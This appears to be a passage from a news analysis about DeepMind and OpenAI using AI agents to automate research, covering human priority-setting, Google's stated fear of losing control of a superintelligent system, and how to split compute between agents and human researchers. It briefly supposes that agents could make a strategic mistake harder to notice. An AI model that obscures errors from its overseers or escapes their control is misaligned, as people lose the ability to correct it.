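OpenAI states that "people still set our research priorities". According to GoogleWatchBlog, DeepMind has no process that produces the next Gemini automatically. Kavukcuoglu said that Google will never give up human oversight completely, because the company fears losing control of a superintelligent system. He also wants to keep training models on human data, even though they now generate much of their own, because human data keep them useful in everyday work and teach them how people want to work.

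Setting priorities may be the most damaging of these tasks to get wrong. Google neglected coding in 2025. If agents had run its experiments perfectly, it would probably have had a better chatbot, but it would still have been late with a coding model. The agents might even have made the mistake harder to notice, because the experiments would have kept producing improvements.

If DeepMind gives compute to agents, it also has to decide how many of Gemini's chips they get, and human researchers will want the same chips. To base that decision on evidence, DeepMind could give agents and human teams equal, randomly assigned amounts of compute and compare how many of their ideas end up in the final model. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure the elasticity itself. A laboratory could do this by giving some teams extra chips and others extra researchers, which would produce better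 evidence than ten years of wage and price data.
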